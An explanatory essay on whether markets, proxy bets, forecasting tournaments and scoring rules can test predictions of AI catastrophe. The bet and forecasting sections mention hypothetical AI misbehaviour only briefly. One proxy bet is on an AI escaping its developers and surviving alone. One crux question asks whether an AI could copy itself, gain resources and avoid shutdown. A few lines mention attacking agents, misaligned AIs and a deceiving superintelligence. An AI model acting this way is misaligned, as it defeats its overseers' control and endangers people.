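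The writer Tom Chivers's median expectation was that AI would greatly boost the economy, which would make a short sale a terrible idea. He also saw a smaller chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make a short sale pointless. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include earlier disasters that would leave short sellers time to collect their profits.

A put option's value to a pessimist about AI depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is to begin with a market crash that leaves time to spend the money. Suppose a put costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 if the market crashes within the year, and the chance of an ordinary crash is 4%. The pessimist gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance in the same year. If he thinks a quarter of catastrophes would begin with such a crash, his chance of collecting is about 6.5%, and the option is worth $6,500 to him. If he has the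 same P(doom) but thinks only one in twenty would, his chance is about 4.5% and the option is worth $4,500, less than it costs.

At a conference in 2024, some pessimists told Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise because a superintelligence would deceive people. He replied that they were in effect predicting that neither events nor their own arguments would persuade additional investors. He asked why anyone should hold the view now if twenty more years of evidence would persuade nobody.

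This is a good question for someone who expects human extinction to be a long way off, but less so for someone who expects it in three years. It also assumes that worried investors will sell. An investor who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of making companies very profitable has little reason to move her money into cash, because cash and shares would be equally worthless if everyone died.

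A suitable financial product may also be hard to find. One person who took up the challenge assumed a 10% chance of a very bad outcome 4 to 20 years away. Long-dated protection was expensive, and one fund that held futures on market volatility had lost about 90% of its value in about five years. Buying new puts every year at Cowen's lower figure would cost $80,000 over 16 years.

Cowen suspects that pessimists who don't buy put options know deep down that things won't be so bad. They may instead doubt that there will be a warning before the catastrophe, or think the options cost too much. His challenge is strongest against those who say they expect visible disasters first, since they have less reason to think puts would never pay off.

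### Pessimists who bought AI shares

Many pessimists say they have already invested according to their beliefs by buying shares in companies that would profit from AI. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice. He followed their advice to buy shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and earned a good return. Some also recommend index-fund call options that pay only if the stock market rises sharply.

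Yglesias thinks this advice follows from their view. They believe that AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, but only the first belief helps an investor choose what to buy. He says that for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

Strange Loop Canon objects that people who bought Nvidia bet that AI would become powerful, not that it would become deadly. This is right, and optimists who bought the same shares made the same profit. Cowen adds that buying shares is an easy bet, because someone wrong about AI can still earn a normal return. That is true of a broad fund, but call options expire worthless if the boom doesn't come, so pessimists who bought them did risk money, though only on the part of their view that they share with optimists.

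### The argument from interest rates

Interest rates offer a better test, because the expectation of death should affect them even if no crash comes first. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 in *AGI and the EMH*. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices already reflect what investors know.) People save to have money later, so someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to save, and someone who expects to be enormously rich has little reason to. If many investors expected either, they would save less and try to borrow more, which would push up the real (after-inflation) interest rate.

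In its simplest form, the relationship is

r = ρ + m + σg,

where r is the yearly real rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. (Chow and colleagues include m in ρ.) They set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, it would be 31%.

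According to the same equation, fear of extinction should raise the rate. A 48% chance of extinction by 2045 is equivalent to a constant risk of about 3.4% a year for 19 years, which would raise the rate from 3% to 6.4%. A 20% chance would raise it to about 4.2%.

At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%, and none of the real rates that Chow and colleagues examined had exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or the market was badly wrong and investors could profit by betting that rates would rise. Low rates are evidence against the early arrival of either beneficial or harmful transformative AI, although high rates would not have shown which of the two investors expected.

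*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. When the growth forecast was one percentage point higher, the real rate was on average about half a point higher. If that relationship held for much larger changes, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise rates by about 15 points, still an extraordinary increase. But growth forecasts explained at most 27% of the variation in rates, and usually far less.

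They had no direct evidence on extinction risk, so they looked at how individuals respond to the prospect of death. After a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The Cold War evidence is unclear. The 2023 post reports that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, but the later paper mostly reports the opposite. People with a fatal diagnosis change their spending surprisingly little, so fear of extinction may also raise interest rates by less than the equation implies.

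### Who would correct a wrong interest rate

Investors usually correct a wrong price because they can profit by doing so. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this incentive fails for AI, because a bet on its early arrival ties up an investor's money until she is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. According to the reply, she would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending is too small to move interest rates. A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* added that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

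An investor can profit sooner if others come to share her view. At a real rate of 1.6%, a bond that pays an inflation-adjusted $100 in 30 years costs about $62. If the rate has risen to 4% a year later, the bond is worth about $32, and someone who sold it short has gained about $30 before costs. But as with shorting shares, other investors must change their minds while she can still use the money.

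Other critics argued that most investors had never considered the question. Financial analysts hardly mentioned AGI, and one critic thought the investors who expected it by the 2030s probably controlled less than $1 trillion, too little to outweigh everyone else. This explanation was plausible in 2023 but is less so now that AI gets so much attention. Even so, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet reflected in interest rates.

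Rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI, such as ageing populations, government borrowing and central bank decisions. The real rate on 10-year US bonds rose from below −1% in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of the year, while the Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation. That rise of more than 2.5 points is over twice what the equation gives for a 20% chance of extinction by 2045. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't expect almost certain doom within a few years, but weaker evidence that they see no serious risk.

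Economists also disagree about whether expecting AI-driven growth should raise interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that it should if AI will redirect workers' income to households according to their wealth. His later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), gives the opposite result: the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Chow and colleagues found that a higher risk of death raises the real rate in every kind of model they reviewed. But if expectations of growth can lower rates, they could hide a rise caused by fear of extinction.

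### How bond yields moved when companies released new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies changes in interest rates instead of their level. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields on US government bonds (the returns investors earn by holding them) changed around those dates, and compared the results with those for 5,000 sets of random dates.

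Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a result this extreme would arise by chance about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, but 13% of the time for 30 days. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus came to expect AGI sooner. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and not statistically significant.

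This fall in rates is the opposite of what the simple equation implies, since faster progress in AI should raise rates whether investors expect wealth or death. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average AI release either lowered the yearly growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It is hard to see why a more capable AI would make investors much less afraid of extinction.

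Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), responding to an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, answered its title question "No". Andrews and Farboodi suggest instead that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because bonds with no direct connection to AI respond to AI releases.

The fall in yields has other explanations. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue that growth makes the US government better able to pay its debts, so good news about AI makes its bonds safer. They cite official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. In a follow-up paper, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around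 releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot distinguish between the explanations with their data, so the falling yields are not good evidence of what investors think about extinction.

### Prices before a catastrophe without warning

Andrews and Farboodi also give a mathematical result that helps explain why share prices are such a poor guide to the perceived risk of sudden extinction. If everyone dies, shares and bonds both become worthless. The chance of extinction therefore doesn't change the ratio of the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date, as long as what investors expect if people survive stays the same. It affects only what people will pay today for money in the future, which is what an interest rate measures.

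High share prices are compatible with a serious risk of extinction without warning. Low real interest rates are some evidence that investors as a group don't expect to die soon, but not that they have judged the danger correctly. Their past profits don't show this either, because an investor who ignores the danger can keep making money until the catastrophe happens.

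## Bets and forecasts on events before a catastrophe

Two people who disagree about AI can choose a more precise test than interest rates or share prices. In a proxy bet, they wager on an earlier, observable event to which they assign different probabilities. A crux is a question whose answer would change at least one person's probability of catastrophe.

Suppose a pessimist has a P(doom) of 20% and an optimist 1%. The pessimist thinks there is a 60% chance that by 2030 an AI will escape its developers and survive on its own for a month, while the optimist thinks the chance is 20%. They could trade a contract that pays $1 if this happens. If the pessimist buys it from the optimist for 40 cents, each expects to gain 20 cents. If both put the chance at 60%, no price would give them both an expected gain.

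The same condition determines whether they can expect the event to bring their views of catastrophe closer together. Say the pessimist would move to 26% if an AI escaped and 11% if none did, and the optimist to 3% or 0.5%. Each person's two figures, weighted by their own forecast of an escape, average to their current estimate, as conservation of expected evidence requires. If the true chance of an escape is 40%, the gap between their estimates will shrink on average from 19 percentage points to 15.5. If they had agreed on the chance and been right about it, the average gap would have stayed at 19 points. An escape would still widen the gap to 23 points in this example, because the pessimist's estimate would rise more than the optimist's.

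### The search for a disagreement about takeoff

The fullest search for proxy bets on AI took place in 2021. That September, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about Christiano's essay on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff in which the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at roughly the usual rate of 3.5% it takes 20 years. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

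Christiano suggested betting on an easier threshold, a single year of 10% world growth before doom, which he thought very likely and Yudkowsky thought would be hard to reach. But he immediately saw a problem, telling Yudkowsky "you don't get to win until doom". Christiano would win as soon as such a year occurred, but Yudkowsky could win only if doom came first. Christiano later suggested declaring Yudkowsky the winner once doom looked too close for four more years of growth, for instance if the economy grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before, though he admitted that this was unsatisfying.

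Yudkowsky and Christiano also considered betting on how much money AI would earn. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep most of AI's usefulness out of the economic statistics. He said a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved it. Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to unexpectedly produce a very profitable model, even if someone could unexpectedly produce one that ended the world. This ruled out most of the easily specified tests, since earnings were the only general measure they had of whether people cared about a technology.

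Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code, seemed a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano guessed that its value would quickly reach some figure below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He said he might be persuaded to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast. In principle, someone with a vague forecast can bet against someone with a precise one. For example, if Christiano gave a 60% chance to revenue within a certain range and Yudkowsky gave it 20%, both should accept a bet at odds implying 40%. But they didn't agree on a range, and Yudkowsky worried that competition would hold down earnings even if the technology leapt ahead.

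Later that year, in a discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, who also researches AI forecasting, suggested that the two bet on a basket of benchmarks. The bet would be on whether more than a certain number of the benchmarks would rise faster than the trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but expected the negotiations to fail, because he and Christiano each believed that his own theory fitted the present world, and both would get similar numbers from the same graphs. If Yudkowsky pointed to a trend towards faster jumps, Christiano would forecast that the trend would continue.

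Cotra then proposed looking for questions on which Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Yudkowsky liked this idea because Christiano could earn credit by beating the superforecasters, whether or not Yudkowsky bet against him. Yudkowsky also considered investing his $6,000 retirement account as Christiano and his ally Carl Shulman advised, so that he would notice if their way of thinking worked.

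Christiano had already made one forecast of this kind, predicting that Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI because competitors would erode the high markup on its chips. He had lost on the same idea over the previous year, when the semiconductor companies he preferred rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. He was wrong again over the next four years, when Nvidia's shares rose far more than those of TSMC, the chip manufacturer he had offered as a comparison. Yudkowsky had made no opposing forecast, so the result counts against Christiano's judgement of the chip market but doesn't support Yudkowsky's theory of takeoff.

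Christiano was most annoyed that Yudkowsky kept claiming credit for earlier surprises. Yudkowsky had written that people with views like Christiano's were caught unprepared by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano replied that anyone who wants to say this about future developments must say beforehand what they expect. In another conversation that month, published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he complained that "it doesn't seem like you have any short-term predictions about AI being different". He accepted that their real disagreement might have no observable consequences before a catastrophe, but he didn't think Yudkowsky should then claim that his worldview had made great predictions.

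Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument about AlphaGo shows how hard it is to decide afterwards who deserves credit for a prediction. Christiano cited a 2014 graph showing that Go programs had been gaining about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year. He first thought that AlphaGo's successor was about five years ahead of this trend, then changed his estimate to ten. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen the unit in hindsight to make progress look smooth. He also recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, but a reader found that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open had given it a 65% chance the day before the first game.

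Even a successful bet on takeoff would have provided little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Christiano told Yudkowsky that the basic reason to fear AI was almost unrelated to takeoff speed, although a fast takeoff would make early preparation more valuable. Yudkowsky imagined AI doubling the economy over four years before anyone built a dangerous system, and answered "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES."

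### The olympiad bet

They did find one disagreement they could settle within a few years, over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky said his probability was at least 16%.

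Christiano began at 4%. He then considered how a very impressive theorem-proving program would have done in ten past contests. A gold medal looked unlikely in four years, difficult but possible in four, and quite possible in two, partly because contestants had sometimes won gold by solving only four problems. He raised his estimate to 8% for a gold medal but kept 4% for solving the hardest problem. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) recorded final forecasts of below 8% for him and above 16% for Yudkowsky. They were forecasting whether an AI built before the contest would win gold within its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025.

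Christiano said that if Yudkowsky won, he would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", and no money was at stake. One bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability Christiano had, so a gold would double a neutral observer's odds that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. An observer who began undecided would move to 67% for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold and to 52% for Christiano if none did. Some readers thought a doubling was too much for a question on which each man had spent little time, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update less.

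He also said beforehand how a gold medal for an AI would change his other estimates. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, to be consistent he would have to lower these estimates to about 24% and 28% if no AI won it. Very few participants in the debate over doom have said in advance how a result would change their estimates.

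The bet's short description left many details open. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained when he would concede, writing on the page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* at Manifold, a play-money prediction site.

| Christiano's condition | What happened in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers built the AI before 15 July and did not adjust it after seeing the problems | OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google DeepMind on 21 July; Christiano had promised the benefit of the doubt to attempts made within a week |
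| The AI solved enough problems completely, with no partial credit | Each company's system solved five of the six |
| It took no more than four and a half hours for each day's problems | OpenAI reported two sessions of that length |
| The company's grading was defensible | The olympiad certified Google's result but not OpenAI's |

Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI ran its own test of its model on the problems. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model had no tools or internet access. Christiano's rules allowed companies to grade their own work, so this did not disqualify OpenAI, and a single success was enough for him to lose. A commenter on his original post reported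 that Christiano had confirmed the result and that the Manifold market had resolved to "yes".

Christiano's lower forecast held up in the 2025 contest. Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both systems scored 35 points out of 42 and failed on problem 6, which was the hardest problem of the year under a rule Christiano had set in advance.

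But he was wrong about the method. He thought gold would most likely go to a traditional theorem prover in a year with a low medal threshold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes OpenAI's claim that its gold-medal system was a language model trained with general-purpose techniques, with nothing specific to the olympiad. This makes the result more informative about AI in general than a win by a specialised program would have been.

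Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the medal was only a small step. Five of the 2025 problems were easy or medium, and AI systems could already solve similar ones, though less reliably. The sixth was one of the three hardest since 2000. If the set had included a problem between those levels of difficulty, the same systems might have missed gold or shown more clearly what they could do. This objection applies more to what people could learn about AI in July 2025 than to the bet, which concerned what forecasters expected in 2021. Christiano said shortly before the contest that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

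The medal is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's theory of AI. He had thought it more likely than not that no AI would win gold. One reader of the 2022 post put the chance at 30%, and another thought most people in deep learning would go above 16%, so expecting a medal did not require believing in sudden takeoff. Christiano had also warned that the question tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The question was a poor test of whether progress is smooth where many people compete, because few people had been working on theorem proving.

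Christiano wanted a larger set of bets. If Yudkowsky won seven at the same odds, and the questions were independent, the results would favour him by 128 to 1, which would be strong evidence about his judgement. The two also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction too, but they couldn't find a clear disagreement that would be settled before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky had named three events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in four years, and a company spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano didn't expect the first, and expected the third only after people had already faced the danger from AI.

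### Wagers with sceptics

Caplan has made proxy bets as well as his prepaid bets on extinction. In early 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, he bet Barnett that no AI would earn As on at least five of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March, which brought Barnett much closer to winning. Barnett is the critic who calls doom theories untestable, but Yudkowsky could have taken the same side of this bet. It therefore tests Caplan's view of how quickly AI will improve but doesn't test the argument about doom.

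Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is closer to the subject of catastrophe. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky thinks AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

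Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000, with both sums adjusted for inflation. Karnofsky should therefore want the bet if he thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that either outcome happens and he gets paid, and Caplan should want it if he thinks the chance is lower. Output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, while 3.5% a year would double it.

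Caplan is the judge, and has agreed to count production that official statistics might miss, such as factories that AIs build in space for their own purposes. Karnofsky could therefore win because AI has made everyone rich or because misaligned AIs are producing enormous quantities of things that nobody wants, so a fourfold rise in output would not tell us who controls it.

A collapse would be more direct evidence of catastrophe, though a war or pandemic could also cause one. But if either man dies before the bet is resolved, the money is no longer due, and the backup judges Caplan named decide only who won. If humanity goes extinct, Karnofsky can't collect and no judge can declare him right. The bet's growth terms also divide pessimists. Yudkowsky expects nearly normal growth until a sudden end, so he would expect Caplan to appear to be winning for most of the period. Christiano's 2021 forecasts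 are closer to Karnofsky's side.

A play-money market on Manifold, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, offers a better test of the disagreement. Traders bet on whether Yudkowsky would then admit that he had been wrong. The economy counts as mostly automated once advanced AI systems receive a larger share of world output than human workers do. If some people are still alive within 24 months of that point, Yudkowsky has the same 24 months to admit his error clearly and publicly. Traders had put the chance of an admission at 46%, with very little play money at stake.

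Survival under these conditions would be much stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's theory than any exam result, because AIs would by then be running most of the economy. But the market's rules cancel it if everyone dies, so its price is a forecast of how Yudkowsky will behave if people survive and doesn't measure how likely they are to survive.

### Forecasting tournaments

Individual bets depend on who negotiates them, but the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to study the disagreement with larger groups. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and exchanged arguments with other teams. The institute offered rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

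The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance, and the median expert about 12%, of a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to score the long-term forecasts, and nobody would be left to pay if humanity went extinct. It therefore rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would say. This encourages them to think carefully about which arguments others will find convincing, but if a whole group shares a mistake, its members can score well by repeating it.

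Participants who discussed the tournament online criticised both sides. One said he wasn't really a superforecaster, though the organisers apparently counted him as one. He recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion and that one member thought humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another participant said that most of those worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and had not addressed the best criticisms. A commenter outside the tournament suspected that people choose to study extinction because they already think it likely, which would raise the experts' estimates. These are individual recollections and suspicions, but they are reasons not to treat either median as the settled view of well-informed people.

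In 2025, the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Yudkowsky had given 16%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

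This counts against deferring to superforecasters on how soon powerful AI will arrive. However, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions, many of which were not about AI. The institute also found little relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Participants therefore could not use forecasting accuracy so far to decide whether to believe the 0.38% or the 3% estimate.

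*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute's next study, looked for the cruxes of the dispute. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for several weeks of reading and discussion. By the end, neither group had moved far towards the other, and the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

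The participants proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and estimated how each answer would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point, or 5%, on average. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came closer to such behaviour than earlier systems, but METR did not report that they could survive on their own.

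The small effect might mean that the groups had not yet thought of the right question. It might also mean that they can't learn much from any event before 2030, as Kokotajlo would expect. The study gives some support to another explanation, that they disagree partly about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, which included a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many sceptics apparently accept that AI could eventually go very badly wrong but think that this century is too soon, and a question about the next few years can't do much to test a belief about such a long period.

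### Betting on protective policy

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a proxy bet for people who expect to die. A pessimist bets that governments will adopt a policy that makes survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centres or an agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. The pessimist wins money if the policy passes, in which case he expects to live longer, and loses money he may not have had long to enjoy if it fails. Anyone who thinks the policy is unlikely can take the other side, even if they don't want faster AI.

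The pessimist can therefore accept odds that would look bad to everyone else. Suppose he thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing, and that he will live long enough to enjoy the money with probability 80% if it passes and 20% if it doesn't. A contract costs c dollars and pays $1 if the moratorium passes. He breaks even when

0.1 × 0.8 × (1 − c) = 0.9 × 0.2 × c,

which gives c = 0.31. He should be willing to pay up to 31 cents for a contract that is worth only 10 cents to someone who doesn't fear extinction.

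This solves the problem of collecting but makes the bet hard to interpret. Someone who gives the moratorium a 31% chance and has no fear of AI would pay the same price. A reader of Lermen's proposal pointed out that such bets also make the market less useful for forecasting, since enough pessimists buying contracts at 31 cents would make the moratorium look three times as likely as they believe it to be. To infer the pessimists' P(doom) from the price, one would also need to know how likely they thought the moratorium was and how much they thought it would help.

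Another reader doubted that money is always worth more in the safer world. Campaigners no longer need much money if governments adopt excellent policies, and more money won't save anyone if no useful policy is close to passing, so money may do the most good when a policy narrowly passes or fails. Lermen replied that he was thinking of money a person spends on himself. Another commenter noted that even then, a well-aligned superintelligence might make goods so plentiful that the winnings hardly mattered. Lermen's scheme works best for a pessimist who expects a policy to delay superintelligence and leave ordinary life mostly unchanged.

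The bet could also affect the policy. One objector said that a pessimist who stakes $100 on a moratorium gives himself a reason to support it but offers everyone else a $100 bounty for blocking it. At 10 cents a contract, his $100 would pay $1,000 if the moratorium happened, a profit nine times as large as the bounty. Both sums would be small compared with what AI companies have at stake. The objector's stronger point is that the money is locked up until the market resolves, and a campaigner who thinks the next few years are decisive would rather spend it on the campaign.

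Another participant preferred to bet on smaller disasters and offered a wager that AI would cause more than 0.001 deaths per 100,000 people by 2050. If that is a yearly rate, it means about 80 deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. An optimist could expect that many deaths from driverless cars or bad medical advice and still think human extinction very unlikely.

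## What could refute a probability of catastrophe

A pessimist who has lost several proxy bets can answer that he never forecast any particular observation and only gave catastrophe a 20% chance. An uneventful year doesn't refute that estimate, just as a dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 20% chance of rain.

The answer is correct, but it protects some estimates much better than others. If Anna gives extinction by 2030 a 50% chance and Ben gives it 5%, then Anna gives survival a 50% chance and Ben gives it 95%. By Bayes' rule, finding people alive in 2030 should multiply the odds in favour of Ben's estimate by 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9. An observer who at first considered the two estimates equally likely to be right should then be 66% confident in Ben's.

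| Higher estimate of extinction by a given date | Lower estimate | How strongly survival favours the lower estimate | Confidence in the lower estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 95 to 1 | 99% |
| 95% | 50% | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 50% | 5% | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |

Survival is strong evidence against a forecast of near-certain doom but hardly any evidence against a forecast that gave doom a modest chance. If one person gives extinction a 5% chance in every decade and another gives it 0.1%, humanity would have to survive for about 600 years before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1.

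The calculation needs a date, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives none for its conclusion. But if somebody built a superintelligence and people were still flourishing long afterwards, that would favour a 3% estimate of catastrophe over a 95% estimate by about 19 to 1.

A P(doom) also takes into account what people are expected to do about the danger. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) illustrated the problem with an asteroid. If astronomers were sure that we would deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect it. For an asteroid, we can at least estimate the danger if people do nothing. The reader saw no such baseline for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of building a good product. If a pessimist gives a 40%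 chance of doom without strict regulation and 10% with it, and governments regulate strictly, survival tests only the 10% estimate.

### Scoring forecasts when only survivors keep score

Forecasters usually compare their records with a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If people survive until 2030, Anna scores 0.25 and Ben 0.0025. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher scores are better. Anna gets −0.69 and Ben −0.05. The gap of 0.64 is the natural logarithm of 1.9, so this rule measures the same evidence as the ratio does.

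Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. If Anna believes 50% but says 5%, she should expect a Brier score of about 0.45 instead of 0.25, where lower is better. But a single question can't separate skill from luck, and for rare events it may take an enormous number of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G, we would need around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and around a trillion under the Brier rule. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers.

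This is too pessimistic about detecting exaggeration. In their example, only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and because F and G answer different questions, luck on the ordinary questions hides the difference between F and G. Checking only G's 1% forecasts could reveal a gross exaggeration far sooner, because if 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance of none happening. The check would still be of limited use for AI, because a person may exaggerate the risk of bank failures and plane crashes without exaggerating the risk from AI.

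Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring pushes estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to report a figure near the top of her range. If she thinks the true chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, her middle value is 0.1%, but her best forecast is the average, 3.4%. This is the right figure to use if she has to act, because it is her overall probability of extinction. But it misleads a listener who assumes that most of the values she considers plausible are close to 3.4%.

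Extinction causes a worse problem, because nobody would be left to calculate a score. If Anna cares only about the scores she will live to receive, her best forecast is 0%, whatever she believes. Suppose the risk really is 50% on each of a thousand planets like ours. Ben has the better score on the roughly 500 that survive. On the others, the result favours Anna by 10 to 1, but nobody is there to record it, so every recorded score favours Ben even though Anna's figure was right.

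Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that a similar effect casts an "anthropic shadow" over the record of natural disasters. Observers exist only on planets whose past allowed them to evolve, so they will find few signs of recent catastrophes of the most destructive kind, even if such catastrophes are common, and may underestimate the danger. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has replied that this effect does not bias ordinary reasoning from the historical record. A familiar example supports his conclusion. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could never have observed the other outcome, but his survival is still a good reason to think that the marksmen meant to miss.

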